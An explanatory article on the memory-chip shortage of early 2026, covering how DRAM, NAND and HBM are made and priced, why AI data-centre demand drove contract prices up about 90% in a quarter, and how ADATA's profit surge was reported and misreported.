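# Memory makers' record profits in the first quarter of 2026

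## How memory chips are made and sold, and why AI made them scarce

Memory chips are the semiconductors that hold data and programs in computers, phones, cars and servers. The business has long had gluts and shortages, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was in a severe shortage because companies building data centres for artificial intelligence wanted more memory than the world's factories could make. The prices that large buyers pay rose by about 90% in three months, and memory firms reported some of the largest profits in their history. Chipmakers and the firms that resell their chips both earned a great deal, but in different ways. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, Micron of the United States, and Nanya and Macronix of Taiwan make the chips. ADATA, Apacer and Team Group, all Taiwanese, buy chips from such manufacturers and sell them as finished products.

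### The kinds of memory

DRAM, short for dynamic random-access memory, is the fast working memory that a processor reads and writes while a program runs. Each bit is stored as electric charge in its own microscopic capacitor, and the charge drains away when the power goes off. DRAMeXchange's *FAQ*, a guide from the price-tracking division of the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, divides DRAM into types for PCs, mobile devices, servers, graphics cards, and "specialty" products such as televisions and cameras. PCs and servers use DRAM built to the older DDR4 standard or the newer DDR5. Phones use low-power versions, whose names begin with LPDDR.

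Flash memory keeps its contents without power. NAND flash, the high-capacity type, goes into solid-state drives (SSDs), phones and memory cards. Its cells are transistors that trap charge, and manufacturers can design each cell to hold from one to four bits. The four-bit type, QLC, is slower but gives the most storage for the money, so it suits very large drives. NOR flash, the low-capacity type, can be read directly by a processor, a few bytes at a time, and device makers mostly use it for the code that starts a machine.

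High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin DRAM dies (a die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer) connected by wires that run vertically through the silicon. Manufacturers sell the stacks for mounting right beside AI processors. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM. The HBM4 stack that Micron was shipping in early 2026 holds 36 gigabytes in 12 layers, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). Buyers pay for the speed at which data leaves the stack, because an AI processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly. *Total Recall*, a report by Naji for the investment bank William Blair, puts that speed at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second for a stack of the previous generation, HBM3E. An ordinary DDR5 module manages 50 to 100 gigabytes a second, so the HBM3E stack is 12 to 26 times as fast.

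### Chip makers, module makers and two sorts of price

A chip maker builds circuits on silicon wafers in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and very expensive machines. It then tests the wafers, cuts them into dies and packages the dies. It can raise its output by processing more wafers, which takes cleanroom space, or by fitting more bits on each wafer, which takes a finer manufacturing process (a "node"). Because output depends on both, memory firms measure it in bits, and "bit shipments" means the number of bits sold.

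A module maker owns no such factory. It buys chips, mounts them on circuit boards or builds them into drives and cards, and sells the result to shops, PC builders and industrial customers. The module business is much smaller than the chip business. TrendForce's *Tight Upstream Supply and Restocking Drive 2024 DRAM Module Revenue Growth* (2025) put the revenue of all DRAM module makers in 2024 at $13.3 billion. The American firm Kingston had 66% of it, ADATA came second, Team Group fourth and Apacer seventh. In 2025 revenue rose 59% to $21.2 billion, with Kingston at 62% and ADATA still second, according to TrendForce figures reported by 蘇 (2026) in *AI搶DRAM！模組市場營收狂飆59% Kingston 穩坐龍頭* on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Chip makers took in $53.58 billion from DRAM in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026).

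Timing matters a lot to a module maker. In the second half of 2024, chip costs had risen and distributors would not pay more for modules, so sales suffered. The timing was better in 2025. 蘇 recounts that some module makers built up large stocks of DDR4 chips from the second quarter, partly because of tariffs and partly because the chip makers planned to stop making DDR4, and that prices then climbed in the second half.

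Memory chips have two prices. Chip makers negotiate the contract price with large buyers, such as PC manufacturers, for a set quantity over a coming period, usually a month or a quarter. The spot price is the price for immediate delivery on the open market, where module makers, distributors and brokers trade. Large module makers also negotiate directly with chip makers and use the spot market to buy any extra chips they need. DRAMeXchange estimates that only 5% to 10% of DRAM output reaches the spot market, so contract prices decide most of a chip maker's revenue. The estimate is rough because it comes from an undated guide whose product lists go back to 2022 and 2023.

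The spot price is normally above the contract price in a shortage. In a glut it falls below the contract price, and sometimes below the cost of production, because holders of excess stock want to get rid of it.

Both prices come from surveys, not from trading on an exchange as share prices do. According to DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center*, staff ask PC makers what they paid and chip makers what they charged, then publish only a high, a low and an average because individual deals are confidential. They update most contract prices monthly, those for phone memory and data-centre drives quarterly, and the main spot prices three times a day. The published contract price excludes special deals between sellers and a few strategic customers. A chip maker's average selling price (its revenue from a product divided by the bits it sold) can therefore move quite differently from the published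 contract price, even when both are correct.

### How the shortage came about

The first AI servers to strain the supply of memory mainly needed HBM, but demand then spread to ordinary memory. TrendForce attributes this to cloud companies moving from mostly training AI models to running them for users (inference), for which they bought general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. It says their orders widened from HBM and the largest server modules to server modules of many sizes. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) also cites a change in server design. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, need ordinary processors to do a lot of coordinating work, and the ratio of ordinary processors to AI processors is moving from about one to four towards one to one. Each ordinary processor comes with its own DDR5 or LPDDR5 memory.

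Demand for NAND in data centres then began to grow faster too. Micron attributes this to AI databases, to moving a model's short-term working data from DRAM to drives, and to SSDs taking over bulk storage. One of Micron's bulk-storage SSDs holds 122 terabytes.

A bit of HBM takes up far more wafer area than a bit of conventional DRAM, because the vertical connections need room on every die and more of the product fails during stacking. In August 2026 Sumit Sadana, an executive vice-president at Micron, put the current ratio at three to one for HBM3E, meaning that making 100 bits of it means giving up about 300 bits of DDR memory. TrendForce News' *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reports that Sadana expects the ratio to rise to nearly four to one by HBM4E, which Micron plans to ramp up in 2027. S&P Global (2026) reported a similar figure from another Micron executive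 in June, "more than three times".

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 units of DDR5 and its owner moves a tenth of the wafers to HBM. If each unit of HBM takes as much wafer as three units of DDR5, the factory now makes 900 units of DDR5 and about 33 of HBM. Its total output falls to 933 units, even though it processes as many wafers as before. If the ratio is four to one, the total falls to 925.

The same production lines make both products, so Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could make this switch in factories they already had (Jishnu and Ansari, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, 2026). By January 2026 the three companies were giving their most advanced processes and their new capacity to HBM and server DRAM. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) reports that chip makers cut supply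 to PC manufacturers and module makers at the same time, and that some PC manufacturers then had to buy from module makers at higher prices. This helps explain how a module maker could do well while its suppliers were rationing it. NAND producers moved output from drives for PCs to drives for data centres. Some also converted NAND lines to DRAM, which was more profitable (TrendForce, *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*, 2026), so the DRAM shortage made the NAND shortage worse.

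HBM is only part of the reason memory became scarce, as profit margins show. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, according to the TrendForce analysis in I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. If a maker gives up three bits of DDR5 for each bit of HBM and gets four times the price, a wafer of HBM brings in about a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5. If the price of DDR5 then doubles and that of HBM does not change, the HBM wafer brings in a third less. Something like this happened, and in March 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said margins were now higher outside HBM, according to TrendForce News' *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026). HBM prices were slow to follow because makers settle them well ahead. Micron had agreed price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply by December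 2025, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Those agreements presumably also keep wafers on HBM that would now earn more as DDR5.

High prices put off some buyers, but the cloud companies kept buying. Micron warned in March that sales of PCs and smartphones could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in 2026, partly because of the memory shortage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), published in August, estimated that the cloud companies' total capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would be 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 share is hard to believe in full, because these estimates together imply that spending on everything except memory (processors, buildings, power) would shrink by about 9% in 2027, in the middle of a building boom. Still, a buyer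 that spends close to half of its capital budget on memory is not very sensitive to the price.

New factories would ease the shortage, but they take years to build. Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and from a new NAND factory in Singapore in the second half of 2028. A second Idaho factory should be running by the end of 2028, and the New York site should start supplying memory in 2030. Buying an existing factory does not save much time. Micron completed its purchase of one at Tongluo, Taiwan, in March 2026 and expects meaningful shipments from it in its 2028 fiscal year, which starts around September 2027. Cleanrooms are also taking longer to build, and each new node now adds fewer extra bits per wafer than the one before.

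Output kept growing. In its March 2026 outlook, Micron expected the industry's DRAM bit shipments to rise by a low-20s percentage during 2026 and NAND bit shipments by about 20%. It also expected data centres to account for more than half of the industry's demand for DRAM and NAND bits for the first time. By June it had raised the DRAM figure to the low to mid-20s, according to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary*. Growth of about a fifth is close to the growth in DRAM demand that Micron had estimated for 2025, but buyers now wanted much more. Micron gains when customers believe that a shortage will last, so its forecasts deserve some caution. In March it expected tight supply "beyond calendar 2026", and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that by October Micron was predicting even tighter supply in 2027 and 2028.

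### From price to profit

A memory factory costs about the same to run whatever its chips sell for, so when the price rises, nearly all of the increase is profit. In the table's invented example, a chip costs 50 to make, and its price rises by 70%, from 100 to 170, while that cost stays the same. The running costs of 20 and the 20% deduction for tax are also invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
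| Price | 100 | 170 |
| Cost of making the chip | 50 | 50 |
| Gross profit | 50 | 120 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 71% |
| Running costs (research, sales, offices) | 20 | 20 |
| Operating profit | 30 | 100 |
| Tax | 6 | 20 |
| Net income | 24 | 80 |

Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Operating profit is gross profit minus running costs. Net income is what remains after interest, tax and other items. Those items can include gains on currencies or on shares in other companies, so net income sometimes jumps for reasons that have little to do with memory. In the example, a 70% rise in price lifts gross profit by 140% and more than triples operating profit, even though the company ships no more chips than before.

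If the gross margin is m and the price rises by a fraction r while costs stay the same, gross profit grows by r/m, and the new margin is 1 − (1 − m)/(1 + r). By this rule, a price rise of around two-thirds should have lifted Micron's gross margin from 57% to about 74%, and the company reported 75%.

The rule also means that profit grows faster when the starting margin is thinner. A firm that makes 10 on a sale of 100 makes 80, eight times as much, after the same 70% price rise at unchanged cost. A large multiple can therefore reflect a poor quarter a year earlier as much as a strong one now, so it matters whether a growth figure is quarter on quarter (against the previous three months) or year on year (against the same quarter a year before). TrendForce's rise of about 90% in contract prices is quarter on quarter, while headlines about profits mostly use year-on-year figures.

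Later figures for the whole industry show that little of the growth came from volume. Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 369% year on year, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. This implies an average price about four and a half times that of a year earlier. The 4% is well below Micron's forecast of twenty-odd per cent for the year, which may be because Counterpoint counts shipments differently. Even if volume had grown 22%, the average price would have nearly quadrupled.

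For a module maker, the assumption of unchanged cost holds only for a while, because its main cost is chips. Suppose it buys the chips for a module at 90 and sells the module at 100, and then both prices rise by 70%. It earns 80 on each module made from the old stock (170 minus 90). Once that stock is gone, it must buy chips at 153 and earns 17. The difference of 63 is an inventory gain, the profit from buying at the old price and selling at the new one. The gain lasts until the cheap stock runs out, or for as long as prices keep rising faster than the firm uses up its stock. If prices fall, the firm may have to sell modules for less than the 153 it paid for their chips.

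## Contract prices: a rise of about 90% in one quarter

TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and the figure was still a forecast when the first profit reports came out in April. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), published on 1 June, put the quarter's rise for conventional DRAM at 93–98%. Until late 2025, the biggest quarterly rises had been around 35%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*.

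### From forecast to outcome

On 5 January TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM would cost 55–60% more than in the previous quarter and NAND flash 33–38% more. On 2 February it raised those forecasts to 90–95% for DRAM and 55–60% for NAND. It expected PC DRAM prices to at least double, and prices of server DRAM and low-power phone memory to rise by around 90%.

A month later, TrendForce's *AI Server Storage Demand Surges* (2026) raised the NAND forecast again, to 85–90%. Few later accounts seem to reflect this revision. Borecraft's *Asus posts record Q1 on AI server tailwind, but profit drops 8%*, a blog post that draws on company documents from May, reports the February ranges for both DRAM and NAND as the actual increases.

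| Published in 2026 | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 55–60% | 33–38% | Forecast |
| 2 February | 90–95% | 55–60% | Forecast |
| 3 March | no change | 85–90% | Forecast |
| 1 June | 93–98% | not covered | Outcome |

The outcome for NAND is less clear. TrendForce's review of the quarter, *Combined Revenue of Top Five Global NAND Flash Suppliers Rose by 83.7%* (2026), reports revenue but no range for contract prices, though it mentions that average selling prices "broadly exceeded expectations".

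The forecast could move this much in four weeks because many buyers and sellers were still negotiating the quarter's prices in January and February. Cloud companies and server makers were working on annual agreements. American phone brands had started closing their deals in late 2025, but Chinese phone brands had to finish their contracts for the fourth quarter of 2025 first. TrendForce follows such talks supplier by supplier. Its *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*, for example, compares the price increases that Samsung, SK hynix and the Chinese chip maker CXMT were each seeking. The January range was an estimate of where unfinished talks would end. TrendForce also learned in the meantime that PC sales at the end of 2025 had beaten expectations, which left even the largest PC makers with shrinking stocks of memory.

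The forecasts had also been too low for the fourth quarter of 2025. TrendForce first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 8–13%, then raised its forecast to 18–23% in late October. It later reported that prices had risen 45–50%.

Omdia, another research firm, puts the rise in the first quarter of 2026 lower, at up to 80%, according to an analyst quoted in DIGITIMES's *DRAM ASPs surged up to 80% QoQ in 1Q26*. The two firms disagree less than it seems, because Omdia's figure is for average selling prices, which normally include HBM, while TrendForce's 93–98% is for contract prices of conventional DRAM alone. In February, TrendForce forecast a rise of 80–85% with HBM included. A small gap remains because Omdia's 80% is a maximum.

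### Why many firms booked less than 90%

HBM accounts for part of the difference. Suppose HBM made up a share h of a firm's DRAM revenue in the previous quarter, and the firm ships the same mix of products in the new one. If the price of conventional DRAM rises by c and that of HBM changes by b, the firm's average price rises by (1 − h)c + hb. If c is 95% and the HBM price doesn't change, the average rises by about 86% for a firm that got a tenth of its DRAM revenue from HBM, and by 57% for one that got four-tenths. HBM contract prices fell in 2026, so HBM reduced the average increase by more than this. SK hynix, which had the highest proportion of HBM in its shipments among the three largest makers, increased its DRAM revenue by 62.5% in the quarter, compared with 93.4% at Samsung.

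A firm's fiscal calendar also affects the price rise it reports. Micron's second fiscal quarter runs from December to February, so it includes one month at the old year's prices and leaves out March. If contract prices jumped on the first day of each calendar quarter and every firm sold the same amount each month, the middle of TrendForce's ranges would imply a rise of about 95% in the average price of a firm that reports by calendar quarter. For a firm on Micron's calendar, the rise would be about 83%, because both its new quarter and the one before include a month at an older price.

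TechInsights' *Memory Pricing Report April 2026* (2026) warns that results vary considerably with the timing and structure of contracts, including long-term agreements. A firm that closes its deals early in a rising market gets lower prices. According to TrendForce, Micron did this in the fourth quarter of 2025 and had the smallest rise in average price of the three largest makers. Product mix also matters, since the prices of a firm with a lot of PC memory to sell rose more than the average.

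TrendForce estimated that DRAM contract prices, including HBM, rose 50–55% in the fourth quarter of 2025, but industry DRAM revenue rose only 29.4%. The three largest makers shipped about as many bits as before, so the average price that makers collected rose by little more than half as much as the contract price. In the first quarter of 2026, the two increases were similar, with prices forecast to rise 80–85% and revenue actually rising 81%. Presumably many of the cheaper agreements had expired by then.

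### What the industry took in

DRAM makers' revenue rose from $53.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $97.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If prices including HBM rose by the 80–85% that TrendForce forecast, shipments were between 2% lower and 1% higher. In that case, buyers paid about $43 billion more for roughly the same amount of memory.

The combined revenue of the five largest NAND suppliers rose from $21.2 billion in the fourth quarter to $38.9 billion in the first. Their share of the market was 89.9% and then 90.9%, according to Evertiq (2026), which implies that industry revenue grew from about $23.5 billion to about $42.8 billion. That is consistent with the 81.7% growth reported in TrendForce's *1Q26 Revenue Ranking among NAND Flash Suppliers* (2026). Some of the growth came from higher volume. Samsung, the largest supplier, shipped much more NAND for servers, and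 buyers of bulk storage turned to high-capacity SSDs because hard disk drives were in short supply.

DRAM and NAND together brought in about $140 billion in the first quarter, up from $77 billion.

### Who paid

American cloud companies had been bringing orders forward since late 2025, and by January they had locked in much of the available supply. TrendForce says they accepted higher prices because they cared more about getting the chips, and that other customers had to accept similar increases to keep their allocations. When chips are scarce, a seller can charge nearly every customer what its least price-sensitive large customer will pay.

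Paying the higher prices did not guarantee delivery. Early in the year, most phone and PC brands could secure only 50–70% of the supply they had planned for, and large module makers received 30–50% of the chips they had requested, according to a report relayed by TrendForce. In the first half of the year, phone brands accepted suppliers' quotes almost unconditionally.

Higher memory prices cut into profits at Asus, a Taiwanese company that sells PCs and PC parts under its own name. Following Dell, it told dealers that it would raise some PC prices from 5 January, citing the cost of DRAM and NAND. According to Borecraft's report on Asus's first-quarter investor presentation, own-brand revenue rose 44% year on year to a record NT$194.05 billion (about $6.2 billion), but gross margin fell from 15.5% to 13.8%, operating profit fell 8% to NT$10.5 billion, and net profit fell 23% to NT$9.8 billion.

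Higher memory prices explain only part of the fall in Asus's profit. Gross profit, calculated from those margins, grew from about NT$21 billion to about NT$27 billion, but operating profit fell because operating costs grew by more. Operating profit dropped from 8.5% of revenue to 5.4%, and the lower gross margin accounts for 1.7 of those roughly 3.1 percentage points. Memory prices can't account for all of the 1.7 points either, because Asus's revenue from AI servers roughly tripled and servers tend to earn thin margins. Net profit also fell because non-operating income dropped 53%. If gross margin had stayed at 15.5%, Asus would have earned about NT$3.3 billion more, which is probably the most that higher memory prices could have cost it in the quarter, unless it also lost sales by raising its own prices.

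Wiwynn, another Taiwanese company, builds servers for cloud companies and fared much better. Wiwynn (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of NT$276.5 billion, up 62.0% year on year, and profit after tax of NT$14.1 billion, up 44.1%. Its gross margin was 7.6%, and profit after tax fell to 5.1% of revenue from about 5.7% a year earlier.

From April Wiwynn changed how it buys memory for certain customers. It now acts as their purchasing agent and leaves the cost of that memory out of its revenue. Suppose a server rack sells for 100, of which memory is 30 and Wiwynn's gross profit is 7.6. If memory doubles in price and Wiwynn passes on the exact cost, the rack sells for 130 and the gross margin drops to 5.8%, although Wiwynn earns the same amount of money. If Wiwynn buys the memory only as an agent, it records a sale of 70 and the margin is 10.9%. (The share for memory is invented; the 7.6 is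 Wiwynn's own margin.)

Wiwynn's April figures fit this pattern. Revenue fell 16.14% from March to NT$82.7 billion, while the company shipped more racks and its margins improved. Wiwynn expected the change to have no effect on its total profit for the year. The cloud company ultimately pays for the memory under either arrangement, which is why a server maker could report record first-quarter profit while a PC brand's profit shrank. Because of the new method, a fall in a server maker's revenue in 2026 does not necessarily mean weaker demand.

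### The rest of 2026 and the forecasts for 2027

Prices kept rising after March. On 1 June, two months into the second quarter, TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 58–63% from the first quarter. In July, its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast much smaller rises for the third quarter, 13–18% for conventional DRAM and 10–15% for NAND. Phone and PC makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

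Long-term agreements also slowed the rise. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that several American cloud companies had signed multi-year contracts that limit what suppliers can charge them. These contracts gave the customers who had done most to push prices up some protection from further increases, which phone and PC makers mostly lacked.

The table tracks the contract price of conventional DRAM by quarter. The index uses the midpoint of each range. The 2027 figures are TrendForce's forecasts of average selling prices for general-purpose DRAM, given in Seoul on 18 November and reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

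| Quarter | Change on previous quarter | Status | Index (Q3 2025 = 100) | DRAM industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | Outcome | 148 | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | Outcome | 288 | $97.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | Forecast, June | 463 | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | Estimate, October | 535 | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | Forecast, December | 601 | – |
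| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | Forecast, November | 647 | – |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | Forecast, November | 682 | – |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | Forecast, November | 699 | – |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | Forecast, November | 717 | – |

Contract prices rose more in absolute terms in the second quarter than in the first, by 175 points on the index against 140, although the first quarter had the largest percentage increase. Even the modest rise forecast for the end of 2026 would add more to the price of a chip than the 45–50% rise a year earlier did.

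Not everyone accepted TrendForce's lower numbers. In July, *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that chip makers were signalling increases of around 30% for the third quarter, and more for server memory and data-centre SSDs. In October, *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, gave figures that TrendForce had passed on from other reports, with DRAM contract prices rising about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth.

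Revenue offers a rough check on the price estimates. It grew 59.5% in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*, and shipments grew only modestly, which fits TrendForce's 58–63% better than 80%. In the third quarter, revenue grew another 24.5%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). But TrendForce's October estimate, reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), put the price rise for all DRAM, including HBM, at only 8–13%. For both figures to be right, shipments would have had to grow by 10–15% in three months, yet TrendForce itself named contract prices as the main reason for the revenue growth. Its estimate was probably too low again, though the rise may have been less than 40%. TrendForce attributes the higher prices mainly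 to extra orders for server modules from cloud companies that had already signed their long-term agreements.

Counterpoint's figures suggest that the index is about right over the full year to the third quarter. Its average price for all DRAM rose about four and a half times, less than the index, as expected for an average that includes HBM. HBM revenue nearly doubled over that year, while revenue from DDR memory grew sixfold, according to 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The average price was $1.90 per gigabit. At that price, the 16 gigabytes of memory in an ordinary laptop would cost about $243, excluding the cost of mounting the chips on a module.

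NAND followed a similar path for most of the year. Revenue at the five largest suppliers rose 77% in the second quarter, to $68.9 billion, according to TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026). For the fourth quarter, TrendForce forecast that NAND contract prices would rise 15–20%, faster than those of conventional DRAM. Among memory products, it expected only data-centre SSDs to rise in price faster than in the third quarter. By then, makers of consumer devices were cutting back. PC brands fitted smaller SSDs to mainstream models, and phone makers drew on their stocks of storage chips and bought just enough to stay on good terms with suppliers.

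By the fourth quarter, price ceilings in long-term agreements covered nearly half of the DRAM customers bought. TrendForce expected DRAM prices including HBM to rise 15–20% that quarter, more than prices for conventional DRAM alone. HBM, which had previously lowered the average increase, was now expected to raise it.

Memory was still hard to get even as price rises slowed. In late October, Han reported in DIGITIMES (*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026) that chip makers were still restricting shipments. Industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expected total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as makers added capacity. Both could be true if Han's sources were describing the buyers served last, but a cut of that size across the whole industry would be very hard to reconcile with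 TrendForce's forecast.

The 2027 forecasts for DRAM and NAND differ. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter and the decline to spread to every type of NAND product from the second quarter, as 권 reported in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (2026). Chinese cloud companies have reduced their orders for both kinds of memory. American cloud companies quickly took up the DRAM, but their extra NAND orders were too small to make up for the cuts.

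In the same November update, TrendForce cut its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1.153 trillion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). The reduced figures are still 69% and 29% above 2026. Most of the DRAM growth would come from price rises that have already happened, even though prices are expected to level off in 2027. On the index, the average price in 2027 is about 45% higher than in 2026, because 2026 began with prices at less than half their year-end level. Shipments and HBM would have to add only the remaining 16% or so.

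## ADATA: a 17-fold profit rise and the headline drawn from it

ADATA, Taiwan's largest module maker, sells DRAM modules, solid-state drives, memory cards and USB sticks. On 28 April 2026 ADATA (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of NT$26.1 billion and net income of NT$9.98 billion. Of that income, NT$9.53 billion (about $302 million) belonged to the parent company's shareholders, up from NT$526 million a year earlier. Gross margin rose from 13.7% to 55.7% over the same period, according to Taipei Times.

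| NT$ billion | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 9.91 | 15.85 | 26.10 |
| Cost of goods sold | 8.54 | 8.18 | 11.56 |
| Gross profit | 1.36 | 7.67 | 14.54 |
| Gross margin | 13.7% | 48.4% | 55.7% |
| Operating profit | 0.42 | 5.60 | 12.28 |
| Profit before tax | 0.74 | 5.65 | 12.84 |
| Net income | 0.55 | 4.32 | 9.98 |
| Net income for the parent's shareholders | 0.53 | 4.13 | 9.53 |

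ADATA's revenue rose by NT$16.2 billion from a year earlier, while the cost of the goods it sold rose by only NT$3.0 billion. Operating expenses more than doubled, from NT$0.94 billion to NT$2.26 billion, but the increase was small compared with the gross profit of NT$14.5 billion.

### Why some reports said 17-fold and others 28-fold

ADATA said its shareholders' profit rose 17-fold, and its table lists the increase as 1,711%. A 100% rise doubles a number, so a 1,711% rise makes it about 18 times as large. "Up 17-fold" is correct if it means that the increase was about 17 times the old profit, but "17 times as much" is slightly too low.

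The 28-fold figure comes from the same release and refers to the rise in operating profit, which ended up about 29 times as large. Net income grew less because it also includes income that did not come from selling memory, and that income grew much more slowly. It rose from NT$321 million in early 2025, or 43% of profit before tax, to NT$560 million a year later, or 4%.

*ADATA's profit jumps by over 2,800% compared to last year* (Hardwidge, 2026) used the operating figure and explained what it was. The article then compares net income of NT$553 million in 2025, which includes the share of profit belonging to outside investors in ADATA's subsidiaries, with NT$9.5 billion in 2026, which excludes it. The error is small, since net income rose by a little over 1,700% whether that share is included or excluded in both years.

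ADATA's revenue was 2.6 times as large as a year earlier, and the share of revenue that became profit for shareholders was 6.9 times as large, rising from 5.3% to 36.5%. Together, these increases made profit about 18 times as large. The multiple is this high mainly because ADATA had earned so little in early 2025. Profit was 2.3 times as large as in the last quarter of 2025, when prices were already rising. NewMaxx (2026), in *Adata posts over NT$10 billion in profit before tax in 2025*, relayed a DIGITIMES report that ADATA earned almost as much before tax in December 2025 alone as in the whole third quarter.

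### The headline's route from Taipei

Commercial Times, a Taiwanese financial daily, reported on the results of several Taiwanese memory firms in late April. *Memory Manufacturers Earned More In Q1 Than All of Last Year* (Mujtaba, 2026), an article on the hardware site Wccftech, quoted that report in machine translation and named ADATA, Macronix, Apacer, Team Group and Nanya. "Earned" can mean revenue or profit, and the article moves between the two, opening with a "huge boost to revenue" and then turning to ADATA's profit.

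Only ADATA's profit rose 17-fold. Mujtaba reports record revenue and better margins for the other four firms, but gives no multiple for their profits. A line under the headline says that others were seeing a "similar boost", so a reader could easily conclude that all five had multiplied their profits by about the same amount.

Tech4Gamers's *Memory Makers Earn More In Q1 2026 Than In The Entire Year* (2026) resolved the ambiguity incorrectly by stating that five "major memory chip manufacturers" had more revenue in the first quarter than in all of 2025. ADATA's first-quarter revenue was 49% of its 2025 total, which was NT$53.04 billion according to *ADATA revenue tops 2025 full-year total as memory supercycle gains pace* (Han, 2026). Its cumulative 2026 revenue passed that total in June. The article also wrongly described ADATA, Apacer and Team Group as chip manufacturers, when they buy their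 chips.

The claim is true of ADATA's profit. The company stated that its first-quarter net income exceeded its earnings for all of 2025, and later growth rates allow a rough check. Profit attributable to shareholders rose 13-fold to NT$19.94 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *記憶體威剛上半年賺逾6個股本 營收、淨利、EPS全創歷史新高* (高, 2026) on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, which implies about NT$1.4 billion for the first half of 2025. *威剛前3季賺贏過去25年！EPS衝101.47元 陳立白示警DRAM缺貨加劇* (吳, 2026) put third-quarter profit at NT$12.61 billion, up 616.4%, which implies about NT$1.76 billion a year earlier. Adding the NT$4.13 billion earned in the fourth quarter of 2025 gives a total of about NT$7.3 billion for that year. ADATA's profit in the first quarter of 2026 was roughly 30% higher than that total.

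During the 2021 boom, ADATA's first-half profit of NT$2.26 billion also exceeded its profit for all of 2020, according to StorageNewsletter's *Adata* (2021). When a firm's profit margin rises from a low level to a high one, its profit will pass the previous year's total long before its revenue does.

The forecast also changed between reports. Mujtaba and Tech4Gamers both gave a 40% rise in contract prices for the second quarter, and Taipei Times reported that ADATA expected at least that much. Hardwidge's article gave a 40% rise by the end of the year, which is a far milder prediction.

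### How an inventory gain works

Cheap inventory explains most of ADATA's margin. In the invented example in the table, a module maker sells modules each quarter made from chips it bought one quarter earlier, then buys the same number of chips again. It charges 10% more than the current market price of the chips. The example leaves out everything except the chips. The chip price doubles in the second quarter, rises 50% in the third, stays flat in the fourth and falls 20% in the fifth.

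| Quarter | Chip price now | Module price | What the chips cost | Gross profit | Of which inventory gain | Gross margin | Cash left after restocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 9% | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 220 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 55% | 20 |
| 3 | 300 | 330 | 200 | 130 | 100 | 39% | 30 |
| 4 | 300 | 330 | 300 | 30 | 0 | 9% | 30 |
| 5 | 240 | 264 | 300 | −36 | −60 | −14% | 24 |

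Profit can collapse when prices stop rising, even if they don't fall. In the fourth quarter the firm sells at the highest price it has ever charged, but its gross profit drops from 130 to 30.

In the third quarter, revenue grows by half but profit hardly grows, so the margin falls by 15 percentage points even though prices are still rising fast. The chip price has gone up by another 100, so the inventory gain is the same amount of money as before, but it is now a smaller share of much larger sales.

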